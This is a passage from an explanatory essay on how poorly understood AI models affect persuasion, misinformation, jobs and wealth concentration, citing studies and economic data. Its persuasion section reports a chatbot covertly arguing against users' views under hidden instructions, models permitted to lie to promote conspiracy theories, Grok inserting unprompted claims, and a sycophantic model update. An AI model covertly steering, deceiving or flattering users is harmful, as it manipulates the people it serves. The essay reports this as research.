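Most of the change in opinion faded. When the researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human speakers' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate about four and a half months later.

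### Eight weeks of hints and one open argument

In these experiments, people had agreed to talk about politics. A company that wanted to influence its users secretly would have to do so while they were asking about something else. It could do this clumsily, as when the chatbot Grok inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball in May 2025, or try to be subtle.

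Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested the subtle approach. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited registered voters from three US states, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for another eight weeks. One group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against each user's opinion of a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end, people in one of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their opinion.

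The hidden campaign shifted support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point. The 95% confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the effect on this question could have been zero. The single open conversation shifted support by 21 points. On a finer scale that combined three questions, the effect was 0.034 standard deviations for the campaign and 0.36 for the conversation, a tenfold difference.

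The hidden campaign had little effect, partly because the chatbot rarely mentioned a basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the hidden-campaign group never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. Velez and colleagues estimate that even among people who did receive the argument, the effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, and a passing remark is much weaker than a sustained argument. People in this group also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, so a company that tried this could lose customers.

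A small effect could still decide a close vote. If a third of voters used such a chatbot and it always pushed in the same direction, a shift of 1 point among them would change the overall result by a third of a point. That could reverse a vote of 50.2% to 49.8%.

The experiment tested hints that came from hidden instructions. It didn't test a model that had picked up a slight slant in training and showed it on questions that users raise themselves. Such a model would not need to change the subject, and no one could find the slant by reading its instructions. Velez and colleagues argue that auditors could still detect covert persuasion because it has to appear in the chatbot's answers. They could, but only if they asked about the right subjects and had an unbiased answer for comparison.

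### Chatbots that reduce false beliefs

Persuasive models can also correct falsehoods. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it with evidence. Participants' belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations.

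A later study suggests that truth has little advantage in a long conversation, although the earlier results could mean that it has one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with AI models. Some models argued against the theory, and others argued for it, with permission to lie. Both kinds of argument changed people's beliefs substantially, and participants rated the models that promoted the theory as more informative.

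Instructing the models to use only accurate information made them much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. Later corrections also reversed the harm. A developer that controls a model can apply all of these measures without understanding the model any better. But someone who has downloaded a model's weights can leave out the instruction and may be able to train away the refusals.

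### Are the fears overstated?

Felix Simon, who studies AI and society at Oxford, has argued since 2023 that people exaggerate the threat of AI-generated misinformation. In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Simon, Altay and Mercier considered fears that AI would make false information more plentiful, convincing and personalized. They replied that false information is already abundant online, but most people see little of it. Those who see a lot tend to seek it out because they distrust institutions or hold strong partisan views. Producing more won't make people consume more if demand and attention stay the same. AI can also improve reliable news, which people see far more often. They wrote that false information would gain overall only if AI increased its appeal 20 to 100 times as much as it increased the appeal of reliable information.

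Events since then largely support them on propaganda. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) reviewed the 2024 elections and found that the large effects many had predicted did not occur. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, November 2026) accepted that models outperform expert persuaders in experiments but found no evidence of similar success in the real world. Successful covert persuasion might leave little evidence, though, so the lack of evidence is less reassuring than it would be for an open campaign.

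Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, now accepts that AI can persuade people but argues that getting their attention is harder. He cites an estimate that persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 with AI, compared with $100 by traditional methods. The saving is modest because a campaign still has to pay to reach people. Voters also seem to rarely start such conversations themselves. In one week of September 2026, only 0.51% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic figures quoted by Velez and colleagues.

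The argument from demand works less well for accidental errors. Someone who asks a chatbot how to treat a fever isn't looking for false information, but may get it anyway. In 2023, Simon, Altay and Mercier set such errors aside. They expected that tools might mislead some people, but saw no clear way for honest users' mistakes to spread and endanger society. Chatbots have since become a source of information themselves. A Reuters Institute survey cited by the EBU found that in 2025, 7% of people who read news online, and 15% of those under 25, used AI assistants to get news. An error in a widely used model can now reach many people without anyone sharing it.

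### What full understanding would change

If researchers fully understood today's models and nothing else changed, developers could find where a model distinguishes a fact from a guess and make it decline to answer when it is guessing. Hallucinations about birthdays, citations and other facts that follow no pattern should become much rarer. Users would see "I don't know" more often, but they still wouldn't get the missing facts. A company might also let its model keep guessing in some cases because its customers prefer a confident answer.

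Better understanding would probably also reduce unintended flattery, such as that of the faulty GPT-4o update. This flattery matters for news as well as personal advice. A BBC/EBU toolkit lists sycophancy as one way assistants respond too readily to the wording of a question. If developers knew which internal signals made a model accept a false premise, they could weaken those signals and still let the model follow reasonable requests.

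Better test scoring could achieve part of the same improvement without any new understanding of the models. Kalai and colleagues have explained why current tests encourage guessing, and changing the tests requires only agreement among the people who run them. Hallucinations therefore persist partly because of poor incentives, and developers bear some responsibility for that. But even with perfect incentives, a model would have to detect when it lacks the information to answer, and developers would need some way to check that it can.

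Understanding a model would do less to reduce errors that come from bad sources. A fully understood model could still repeat a false report if every website it found agreed with the report. Understanding might help developers see why a model trusted a particular site, but someone would still have to find out what happened at the monastery.

Deliberate propaganda would remain even if models were well understood, and some of it might become more effective. Hackenburg and colleagues needed tens of thousands of conversations to train the model that chose persuasive replies. A propagandist who understood a model's workings might directly find and strengthen the features that make its replies persuasive, or disable the ones that lead it to refuse. The same knowledge would help an auditor find a slant that a company had trained into its model, which could be very hard to detect from the model's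 answers alone. But the auditor would need access to the model's weights, which the companies that run the most popular chatbots keep private.

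## Does the lack of understanding make job losses worse?

The lack of understanding mostly doesn't make job losses worse. Employers replace people with AI when AI is cheaper, and it would be just as cheap to run if researchers understood it perfectly. Opacity protects some jobs, because an employer who can't tell which of a model's outputs are wrong may have to pay someone to check them. But opacity can also lead employers to replace workers with AI when society would be better off keeping the workers, and it means people get little warning of which tasks the next model will take over.

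### Little sign of mass displacement

National statistics so far show little displacement, the economists' term for the loss of tasks or jobs to machines. American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to Carbonaro's *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (2026). Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected them to add more than 90,000. The low unemployment rate is less reassuring than it looks, because it leaves out people who aren't looking for work, and the labour force shrank by about a million over the year, according to Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026). An ageing workforce and changes in immigration also affect these totals, so they can't show how many jobs AI has displaced.

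Comparing occupations is more informative. Economists call an occupation "exposed" if a language model could do many of its tasks or greatly speed them up. If AI were putting large numbers of people out of work, unemployment should have risen fastest in the most exposed occupations. But SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs*, a review by economists at Stanford University, reports that since 2022 the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth.

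Researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale University looked for changes in the kinds of work Americans do, and describe the results in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse—for now*. In the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI barely changed, and the share of unemployed people who came from exposed jobs did not grow. The mix of occupations changed slightly faster than it had after the arrival of computers and the internet, but this began before ChatGPT's release. The researchers acknowledge that their method would detect widespread disruption but might miss smaller effects.

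Some companies have said they are cutting jobs because of AI. SIEPR reports that economists and industry leaders doubt many of these statements, since some of the companies had hired too many people during the pandemic or wanted to free up cash to invest in AI.

### Fewer openings for young workers

The first, small-scale job losses from AI may be among people starting their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million American employees each month. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. The researchers estimate that young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had grown as it did in the others. That shortfall was 15% a year earlier. Experienced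 workers show no comparable gap.

This gap arose mainly because employers hired fewer young people. Young workers also became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and this drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in those with little exposure. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude mostly to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising where people used it mostly to help with their own work, though this pattern is less clear in newer data on how people use Claude.

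Government records show a similar pattern. *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper by Lee Tucker, compared combinations of industry and state. In the fifth most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, but it stayed stable in less exposed industries. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), by Orr, Tucker and Warren, measured the exposure of each college subject by the jobs its earlier graduates had taken. Among new graduates in the most exposed subjects, employment fell by 5 percentage points. Their earnings fell by 13%, partly because more of them took jobs in lower-paying sectors.

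Even a serious problem for this age group hardly affects the national totals. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them worked in the more exposed occupations in 2022. An 11% fall in employment among those exposed young workers therefore removes at most 0.6% of all jobs in the sample. Layoff counts also miss people who were never hired.

### Did AI cause the decline?

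The timing raises doubts about AI's role in the relative decline in early-career employment. America's central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and SIEPR cites two papers that found hiring in AI-exposed occupations fell between those dates. AI models could do little of the work in these occupations in 2022. Tucker estimates that up to a quarter of the decline could be due to interest rates and other monetary policy. Remote work may also have made employers less willing to hire beginners, who learn less when they rarely meet their colleagues.

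Education is another possible explanation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. The difference shrank to 9 points when they compared occupations with similar shares of college graduates, and to 8 points, with a margin of error that includes zero, when they also adjusted for interest rates and remote work. Either a general slump in demand for graduates or AI that mostly replaces what people learn at college would produce this shrinkage. In the second case, adjusting for education hides part of AI's effect. The researchers call their findings descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the whole gap.

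A Danish study, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), came closer to isolating AI's effect because it recorded which workers used AI. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They then compared how earnings had changed for people who used chatbots and for similar people who didn't. The differences were all close to zero, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2% on earnings or hours.

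Humlum and Vestergaard also found that early-career employment in occupations exposed to AI was falling in Denmark, as in the United States. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had not cut early-career jobs more than other workplaces had. That is hard to explain if employers were replacing beginners with the chatbots they had adopted.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Danish data end in December 2024, when most workers were using chatbots rather than agents that can carry out a whole task, while the American gap was still widening in 2026. A comparison between firms can also miss effects that spread from one firm to another. If an accountancy firm uses AI to win clients from a rival, and the rival stops hiring, the drop in hiring will not show up at the firm that adopted AI. Employers might also put off hiring because they expect AI to do the work soon, whether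 or not they use it yet.

Researchers still disagree about how much of the decline to attribute to AI. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* argues that exposure to AI does not appear to be driving the weak job market for graduates. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (Chen, Kane and colleagues, 2025) found that earnings in highly exposed occupations rose after ChatGPT's release. But average earnings can rise simply because employers hire fewer low-paid beginners. AI is probably responsible for part of the decline. The case is stronger for the years since 2024, when models had become much more capable, than for the drop in 2022.

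### A worker for $40 or an AI for $2

None of these studies measured how opacity affects an employer's decision, but a simple calculation shows how it could. Suppose a person does a task for $40. An AI system does it for $2 but gets it wrong 4% of the time, and each error causes a loss of $1,000. Someone can check an output for $25 and will catch every error. The average costs of using AI are then:

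with checking: 2 + 25 = $27

without checking: 2 + 0.04 × 1,000 = $42

A firm that paid for all its errors would use AI and check everything, because that would cost $27, compared with $40 for the worker and $42 for unchecked AI, including its errors. The worker would lose the task, but $25 of the original $40 would still go to a person for checking.

If the firm bears only a quarter of the losses and its customers or the public bear the rest, unchecked AI costs the firm $2 + $10 = $12, so the firm replaces the worker with unchecked AI. The total cost to society is still $42, of which other people pay $30. That total is $2 more than the worker cost and $15 more than checked AI would have cost.

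Poor understanding of a model can contribute to this outcome by making its outputs expensive to check. It can also reduce the share of losses the firm bears, because someone harmed by an error may be unable to prove what caused it. But the firm's decision depends just as much on the law. A law that made the firm pay for every error would give it a reason to check outputs, even if nobody understood the model any better.

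Better understanding of AI can speed up displacement. Suppose it halves the cost of checking to $12.50, so that checked AI costs $14.50. Suppose also that a person does another task for $20, with everything else the same. A firm that pays for all its errors used to keep this worker because AI cost at least $27, but now it replaces the worker with checked AI.

Halving the cost of checking also doesn't change the behaviour of the firm that bears a quarter of the losses. Unchecked AI still costs it $12, which is less than the $14.50 for checked AI. It will check every output only if a check costs less than the $10 of expected losses it would avoid.

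An imperfect detector could do more. Suppose one costs nothing to run and correctly classifies 90% of right outputs and 90% of wrong ones. In every 1,000 outputs, it flags 36 of the 40 wrong ones and 96 of the 960 right ones. Checking only these 132 outputs adds $3.30 to the average cost, and the four missed errors add $4.

| How the task gets done | Cost to society | Cost to a firm that bears a quarter of the losses |
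|---|---|---|
| By a person | $40 | $40 |
| By AI, with every output checked for $25 | $27 | $27 |
| By AI, with nothing checked | $42 | $12 |
| By AI, with every output checked for $12.50 | $14.50 | $14.50 |
| By AI, with only flagged outputs checked for $25 | $9.30 | $6.30 |

With the detector, even this firm would choose to check. That would prevent most of the damage from errors and cut society's cost from $42 to $9.30. But the worker would still lose the job, and people would earn only $3.30 for each task, compared with $40 before AI arrived.

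### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that the worker never makes a mistake. If the worker also made one $1,000 error in every 100 tasks, the true cost of human work would be $50, and even unchecked AI would be cheaper for society. The example also assumes that correcting an error costs nothing. If the worker had to redo the 4% of tasks that the AI got wrong, checked AI would cost $28.60.

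The number of tasks can change too. If the price of a task falls from $40 to $27 and customers buy 60% more, the firm pays as much for checking, at $25 a task, as it used to pay for doing the work (1.6 × $25 = $40). The people who check may not be the people who did the work, though, and "cost to society" here excludes what displaced workers lose while looking or training for a new job.

The example's assumption that AI costs 5 cents for each dollar of labour it replaces is realistic. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), a study of firms' spending, found that the businesses most exposed to AI replaced each dollar of labour with about 3 cents of AI. The calculation also assumes that the firm knows the other numbers, which are harder to find in practice.

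A firm that underestimates an AI's error rate may replace a worker by mistake. If the firm bears all the losses and believes the AI errs 1% of the time when the true rate is 4%, it expects unchecked AI to cost $12 instead of $42. If errors show up immediately, the firm will soon see that they are more frequent than it thought. But a badly drafted contract may cause no trouble for years, and by then the firm may have dismissed the people who could have drafted a good one.

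In *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, Rohde (2026) calls this kind of mistake "capability masking". Managers see plausible output and conclude that they no longer need skilled people, although the work still depends on those people's judgement. The essay contains no new data but cites a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Experienced programmers working on their own large projects took 19% longer with AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them faster. The 19% is out of date because AI has become much better at programming since then, but the trial is still good evidence that skilled people can misjudge whether AI is helping them.

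### When automation saves too little

Economists often analyse automation with a model by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, which treats a job as a bundle of tasks. Machines take over some tasks, which reduces the demand for workers. But automation can also save money that pays for other work, and new tasks appear that people do better than machines. Whether workers gain or lose overall depends on which effects are stronger.

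Acemoglu and Restrepo worry about "so-so automation", in which a machine is just cheap enough to replace a worker but saves little. If AI did the $40 task for $39, a worker would lose $40 of income and only $1 would be left to spend on something else. In the main example, checked AI saves $13 per task, which could help to employ someone elsewhere. Unchecked AI is worse than so-so automation because the firm gains $28 but other people lose $30, so a worker is displaced and society as a whole is $2 poorer.

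Better understanding would make AI systems cheaper to check, so employers could automate more tasks. But each automated task would also save more money, which could create demand for other work. Nobody knows which effect would be larger. Even if total employment did not fall, the people who lost their jobs might not have the skills for the new ones.

Opacity also creates some of the new tasks. In Humlum and Vestergaard's survey, about 17% of chatbot users in workplaces that promoted chatbots had taken on new tasks because of them, compared with 8% of users elsewhere. These tasks included reviewing the quality of AI output. If outputs were easier to check, each would take less work to review, but the total work could still grow if employers used AI for many more tasks.

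### Checking as the limit on automation

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory of the whole economy around the cost of checking. They argue that AI will become so cheap that the scarce resource will be people who can verify what it does. For each task, they compare the cost of automating it with the wage of the person who does it, and the cost of verifying the result with the most that anyone is willing to pay for that. They model the cost of verification as:

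cost to verify = expert's wage × time until an error shows ÷ expert's experience

An error in a computer program may show up within a second, but it can take years to find out that an investment was bad. More experienced people can judge the result sooner, but they charge more. If an expert needs a third of the time, the judgment costs a third less when the expert charges twice as much, and a third more when the expert charges four times as much.

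Catalini and colleagues use the term "runaway risk zone" for tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. The $40 task falls into this zone if the firm bears only a quarter of the losses, because a check costs $25 and the firm will pay at most $10 to prevent errors. If the firm bears all the losses, it will pay up to $40, and the task moves into the "safe industrial zone". Because the zones depend on liability as well as technology, Catalini and colleagues recommend stricter liability and public investment in interpretability.

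Using a second AI system as the checker could reduce the cost. Suppose it costs $1 and catches half the errors. The total cost to society is then $23 ($2 for the AI, $1 for the checker and $20 for the errors it misses), compared with $27 for human checking. But a firm may wrongly think the checker catches everything and believe it is paying only $3. Catalini and colleagues expect this mistake to be common, because an AI system and its AI checker may miss the same errors.

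Catalini and colleagues also argue that automation could make verification more expensive later. People become experts partly by doing routine work early in their careers, so if AI does that work, there will be fewer experts in 20 years to check its output. They call this the "missing junior loop" and cite an earlier version of the ADP study as direct evidence. That study shows that employers are hiring fewer young people in occupations exposed to AI. It doesn't show that AI is the cause, and it is too early to say whether a shortage of experts will follow.

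Evidence from Kenya supports the idea that people need expertise to use AI well. SIEPR describes an experiment in which researchers gave small-business owners an AI assistant. The less skilled owners earned lower revenues and profits than similar owners without it, because they were more likely to follow generic advice that didn't suit their businesses. But in a call centre, an AI assistant helped novices resolve 30% more issues per hour and didn't improve the performance of the most skilled staff. If AI can also train beginners faster, they may need fewer years of routine work to become experts.

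### Little warning of which tasks come next

Workers could prepare for displacement more easily if they knew which tasks AI would master next. Researchers can forecast a model's average prediction error, but they have no theory that predicts which skills the model will have. Even current models' abilities are hard to judge. SIEPR calls them "jagged" because using AI can greatly improve results on one task and worsen them on another that seems similar.

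Past automation is a poor guide to which workers are most exposed to language models. Earlier machines mostly took over routine work that followed explicit rules, so a university degree seemed to offer protection. Catalini and colleagues cite research showing that, with language models, highly educated, well-paid professionals are the most exposed.

Exposure scores are the closest thing to a forecast, but they estimate only where AI could be useful. The Yale researchers found little correlation between how exposed an occupation is and how much people used Claude for its tasks. They also note that AI can outperform doctors at some of the work in radiology, yet radiologists are busier and better paid than ever. What employers automate also depends on law, liability and customers' preferences, which understanding a model would not help anyone predict.

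A worker's current job may also be a poor guide to their future exposure to AI, because people change occupations as they gain experience. In *On-the-job Learning and Automation in Career Paths* (2026), Gaur gives the example of financial analysts, whose jobs are exposed to AI, and financial managers, whose jobs are thought to be less exposed. Many managers began as analysts. In Gaur's model, calibrated with data from LinkedIn profiles, automation of one occupation can lead to more automation further up the same career ladder, and people can soften the effect on wages by choosing different first jobs. But they can do so only if they have some idea of which jobs will be automated.

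Students have to choose a field especially early. Someone who began a four-year computer science degree in the autumn of 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, graduated in 2026 into a very different market for junior programmers. In a Goldman Sachs analysis reported by Fortune (2026), an economist writes that students have usually taken a few years to adjust their choice of subject to the job market. They need time to see how earlier graduates fare, and it is difficult to change subject late in a degree. The economist thinks students may be reacting faster this time because AI gets so much attention. Reacting faster helps only if they move towards work that AI won't soon be able to do.

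Catalini and colleagues offer a partial guide to which jobs are at risk. They expect AI to take over any task whose results can be measured, however prestigious it is. This fits what researchers know about training, since developers can reward a model automatically when a program runs or a calculation is right. It suggests that programmers' jobs are more at risk than therapists'. But the rule can't be used to predict when a task will become measurable, and AI is itself making more things measurable, so the rule would be little help to a school planning its courses for 2030.

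A government can pay unemployment benefits without knowing which occupation will shrink next, but it has to guess when it decides which retraining courses to fund. If it trains 10,000 people for work that AI learns to do before they finish, it wastes their time and its own money.

### What full understanding would change

If researchers fully understood today's models and nothing else changed, most job losses would still happen, because AI would still do a $40 task for $2. Employers have long replaced people with machines that engineers understood completely, such as looms and telephone exchanges. But errors would do less damage, since developers could repair many faults and firms would know which outputs to check.

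Full understanding would save some jobs, because a firm might discover that a model's apparent skill came from a shortcut that would fail on unfamiliar cases, and decide not to use it. Other workers would lose their jobs because AI had become cheap enough to check. Suppose, as an invented example, that AI has displaced 100 workers, and that full understanding would have saved ten of them but displaced 25 others. The total would then have been 115. By the formula used earlier, the share of displacement due to opacity is (100 − 115) ÷ 100, or −15%. A negative share means that opacity prevents more displacement than it causes. The true figure could be positive or negative, since nobody has measured how many employers hold back from AI because they can't check it, or how many use it because they overestimate it.

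The planning problem would also largely remain. With a complete explanation of today's model, a school would know what that model can do, but not what the next one will learn in training. To predict that, researchers would need a theory of how a model's skills depend on its data, its design and the computing power used to train it. Such a theory could give workers years of warning, but AI companies and employers would also learn from it which jobs they could profitably automate next.

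## Does the lack of understanding help concentrate wealth?

The lack of understanding probably helps concentrate wealth a little, but most of the ways AI can make rich people richer would work just as well if researchers understood every model. A firm that pays $2 for an AI system to do work it used to pay a person $40 to do can keep much of the difference as profit. A company that owns one of the few leading models can charge everyone else to use it. The lack of understanding contributes mainly because buyers can't easily tell a good model from a bad one, and because people who lose money through a model's errors can't easily prove that the errors caused the loss.

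### A shrinking share for workers

The labour share is the part of national income paid to workers rather than to owners of capital such as machines, buildings and software. American workers' pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). This year is on track to be the first since 1929 in which workers receive less than half. A second official measure leaves out farms and government, and counts part of what self-employed people earn as pay. It was 52.8% in the second quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*.

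Most of the decline happened before today's AI. On the second measure, the labour share was 63.9% in early 2000 (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*) and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). The share has fallen 11 points since 2000, and at least 7 of those were lost well before ChatGPT's release.

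The past year is harder to explain. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in November that the fall in labour's share of income had become particularly steep. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) attributes part of the fall to changes in how income is assigned to labour and capital, but reports that a downward trend remains after adjusting for these. Barr listed three explanations that researchers have proposed for the long decline: technology that reduces demand for workers, industries dominated by fewer companies, and workers' weaker bargaining power.

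Job losses from AI look too small to explain much of the fall in the labour share. The drop in young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI amounted to at most 0.6% of jobs in the payroll data. If total pay fell by 0.6% and output stayed the same, the labour share would fall by about 0.3 percentage points. AI could also hold down the wages of people who keep their jobs, or raise profits without replacing anyone, but the national figures can't separate these effects from others.

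Pay can rise even when the labour share falls. If national income rises from 100 to 130 while the labour share drops from 55% to 50%, workers' income rises from 55 to 65. Owners' income rises much faster, from 45 to 65.

### When more capital means a bigger share for capital

For most of history, people who accumulated capital have not collected a growing share of income. Trammell and Patel use hammers to explain why in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a widely discussed essay from December 2025. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. As capital accumulates, each unit earns less, while workers become more valuable because they have more tools to use.

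The strength of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms switch between capital and labour when their relative price changes. In an example from Albrecht (2026), *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, wages rise 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, which makes the elasticity about 2.

The effect on income follows from a simple identity:

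capital income ÷ labour income = (return on a unit of capital ÷ wage) × capital per worker

If capital per worker doubles and the elasticity is σ, the return relative to the wage is multiplied by 2^(−1/σ). The ratio of capital income to labour income is therefore multiplied by 2^(1 − 1/σ), which is more than 1 only if σ is above 1. Suppose capital starts with 40% of income:

| Elasticity of substitution | Return relative to the wage after capital doubles | Capital's new share of income |
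|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% of its old level | 25% |
| 1 | 50% of its old level | 40% |
| 2 | 71% of its old level | 49% |

If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 0.5, doubling the amount of capital cuts what each unit earns relative to wages to a quarter, so owners end up with a smaller share of income. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has not been a good substitute for labour in the United States. They therefore reject the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that capital accumulation has always tended to increase inequality.

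Trammell and Patel think Piketty will be right about the future. Once AI and robots can do all the work, including building more robots, adding capital will no longer require adding workers. Capital's share of income would then approach 100%, and incomes would become as unequal as wealth. They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. The highest income figure on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Income inequality could end up even higher than 0.75, because poorer Americans' wealth is largely in their homes, which would gain little from automation, while the Gini coefficient for publicly traded shares is well over 0.9. Trammell and Patel make no claim about when any of this will happen.

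Albrecht finds it plausible that AI will push the elasticity above 1, but points out that this only makes capital's share rise. It might rise from 30% to 70% and stop. To reach 100%, either people must have no advantage over machines at anything, or capital must keep accumulating forever. Investors will keep adding capital only if returns always cover the reward they require for waiting, perhaps 3% to 5% a year, plus whatever value their machines lose. Rapid progress makes machines lose value faster. A $100,000 robot that loses 10% of its value in a year has to earn $14,000 to give its owner a 4% return. If better robots arrive the next year and make it lose half its value instead, it has to earn $54,000.

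The disagreement affects the case for taxing capital. Trammell and Patel argue that a steeply progressive global tax on capital would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality, though they concede that it would slow growth and that countries would struggle to coordinate it. Albrecht replies that such a tax would hurt workers for as long as labour still matters, because less capital means less equipment per worker and lower wages. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, since Trammell and Patel are discussing a fully automated economy and Albrecht is discussing the years before it.

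In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell later examined another way workers might keep a large share, which is by providing goods that people value partly because a human provides them, such as concerts. Someone with a warehouse full of machine-made luxuries might prefer one concert ticket to a second warehouse. If machine-made goods became plentiful enough, people could spend most of their money on one another's work. He still expects the labour share to fall towards zero eventually, because land, patented products and weapons may stay valuable too, and because going to a concert takes time away from machine-made entertainment that might be far better. Zvi Mowshowitz objects to the original essay on broader grounds. In *Dos Capital*, he lists unstated assumptions behind it, such as that the world will go on supporting humanity at all, and considers them unlikely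 to all hold at once.

### Who has gained from the AI boom

Wealth in the United States is already more concentrated than at any time since the Federal Reserve's quarterly records began in 1989. *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (Beren, 2026) reports that the richest 1% of households hold 32.5% of it and the bottom half hold 2.3%. The Federal Reserve's *Net Worth Held by the Top 1%* (2026) puts the top 1%'s wealth at $55.0 trillion in the first quarter of 2026, up from $49.8 trillion a year earlier. The top tenth's share is less certain, because the Federal Reserve's survey of families puts it at nearly three quarters, while its quarterly accounts, including *Net Worth Held by the 90th to 99th Wealth Percentiles* (2026), imply about 68%.

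Rising share prices explain much of the recent increase. Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026) names three years of strong stock market gains as the main driver, and Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026) describes the rally as driven by AI. Rich households gain more from a rally because they hold more of their wealth in shares. A household needs $16.3 million to enter the top 1%, while the median household has $215,000. Suppose shares make up half of the rich household's wealth and a tenth of the median household's. If share prices rise 20% and nothing else changes, the rich household gains 10%, or $1.63 million, and the median household gains 2%, or $4,300.

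AI has therefore contributed to the growing wealth gap, but these wealth gains depend on what investors expect AI companies to earn, and a crash would reverse many of them. The same boom hasn't clearly widened the income gap. Rugaber (2026) reported in *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds* that between 2022 and 2025, the median wealth of the richest tenth of families rose 31%, to $3.6 million, while broad income gains slightly reduced income inequality.

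The link to AI is most direct in the profits of the companies that supply it. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train large models, earned about $120 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2026. In October 2025 it became the first company worth $5 trillion. Overall American corporate profits rose 9% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Crosby, but that figure covers every industry and is only weak evidence about AI.

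A few companies may keep these gains because size is an advantage in AI. If training a model costs $1 billion, a company with a billion users has to recover $1 from each, and a company with ten million has to recover $100. Barr (2026), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, cites work by Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra on how data and computing power favour large developers. He adds that AI speeds up the development of new models, which could give the leaders an unprecedented advantage. These advantages don't depend on a lack of understanding of how the models work. Railways and telephone networks also had high fixed costs and tended towards monopoly.

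### What developers know and their customers don't

Opacity can add to these advantages because the companies that build models know much more about them than anyone else does. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers of general-purpose models on 100 indicators of disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang and Bommasani, 2025) found that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

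The average fell partly because the researchers made several indicators stricter, added new ones, and scored some companies for the first time. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) notes that the average was still four points higher than in 2023. IBM scored highest of the 13 companies, so a developer can disclose much more than most do.

The index measures only secrecy, but secrecy and complexity both make it hard for customers to judge a model. Suppose a well-known company charges $3 for a task and an unknown one charges $1. The customer thinks there is a 20% chance that the cheaper model has a hidden flaw that would cost $20 per task on average. The cheaper model's expected cost is then $1 + 0.2 × $20 = $5, so the customer pays $3 for the well-known one. If customers could inspect the cheaper model and recognise the flaw, they would use that model four times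 out of five and pay $1.40 on average. The well-known company would lose most of these sales or have to cut its price.

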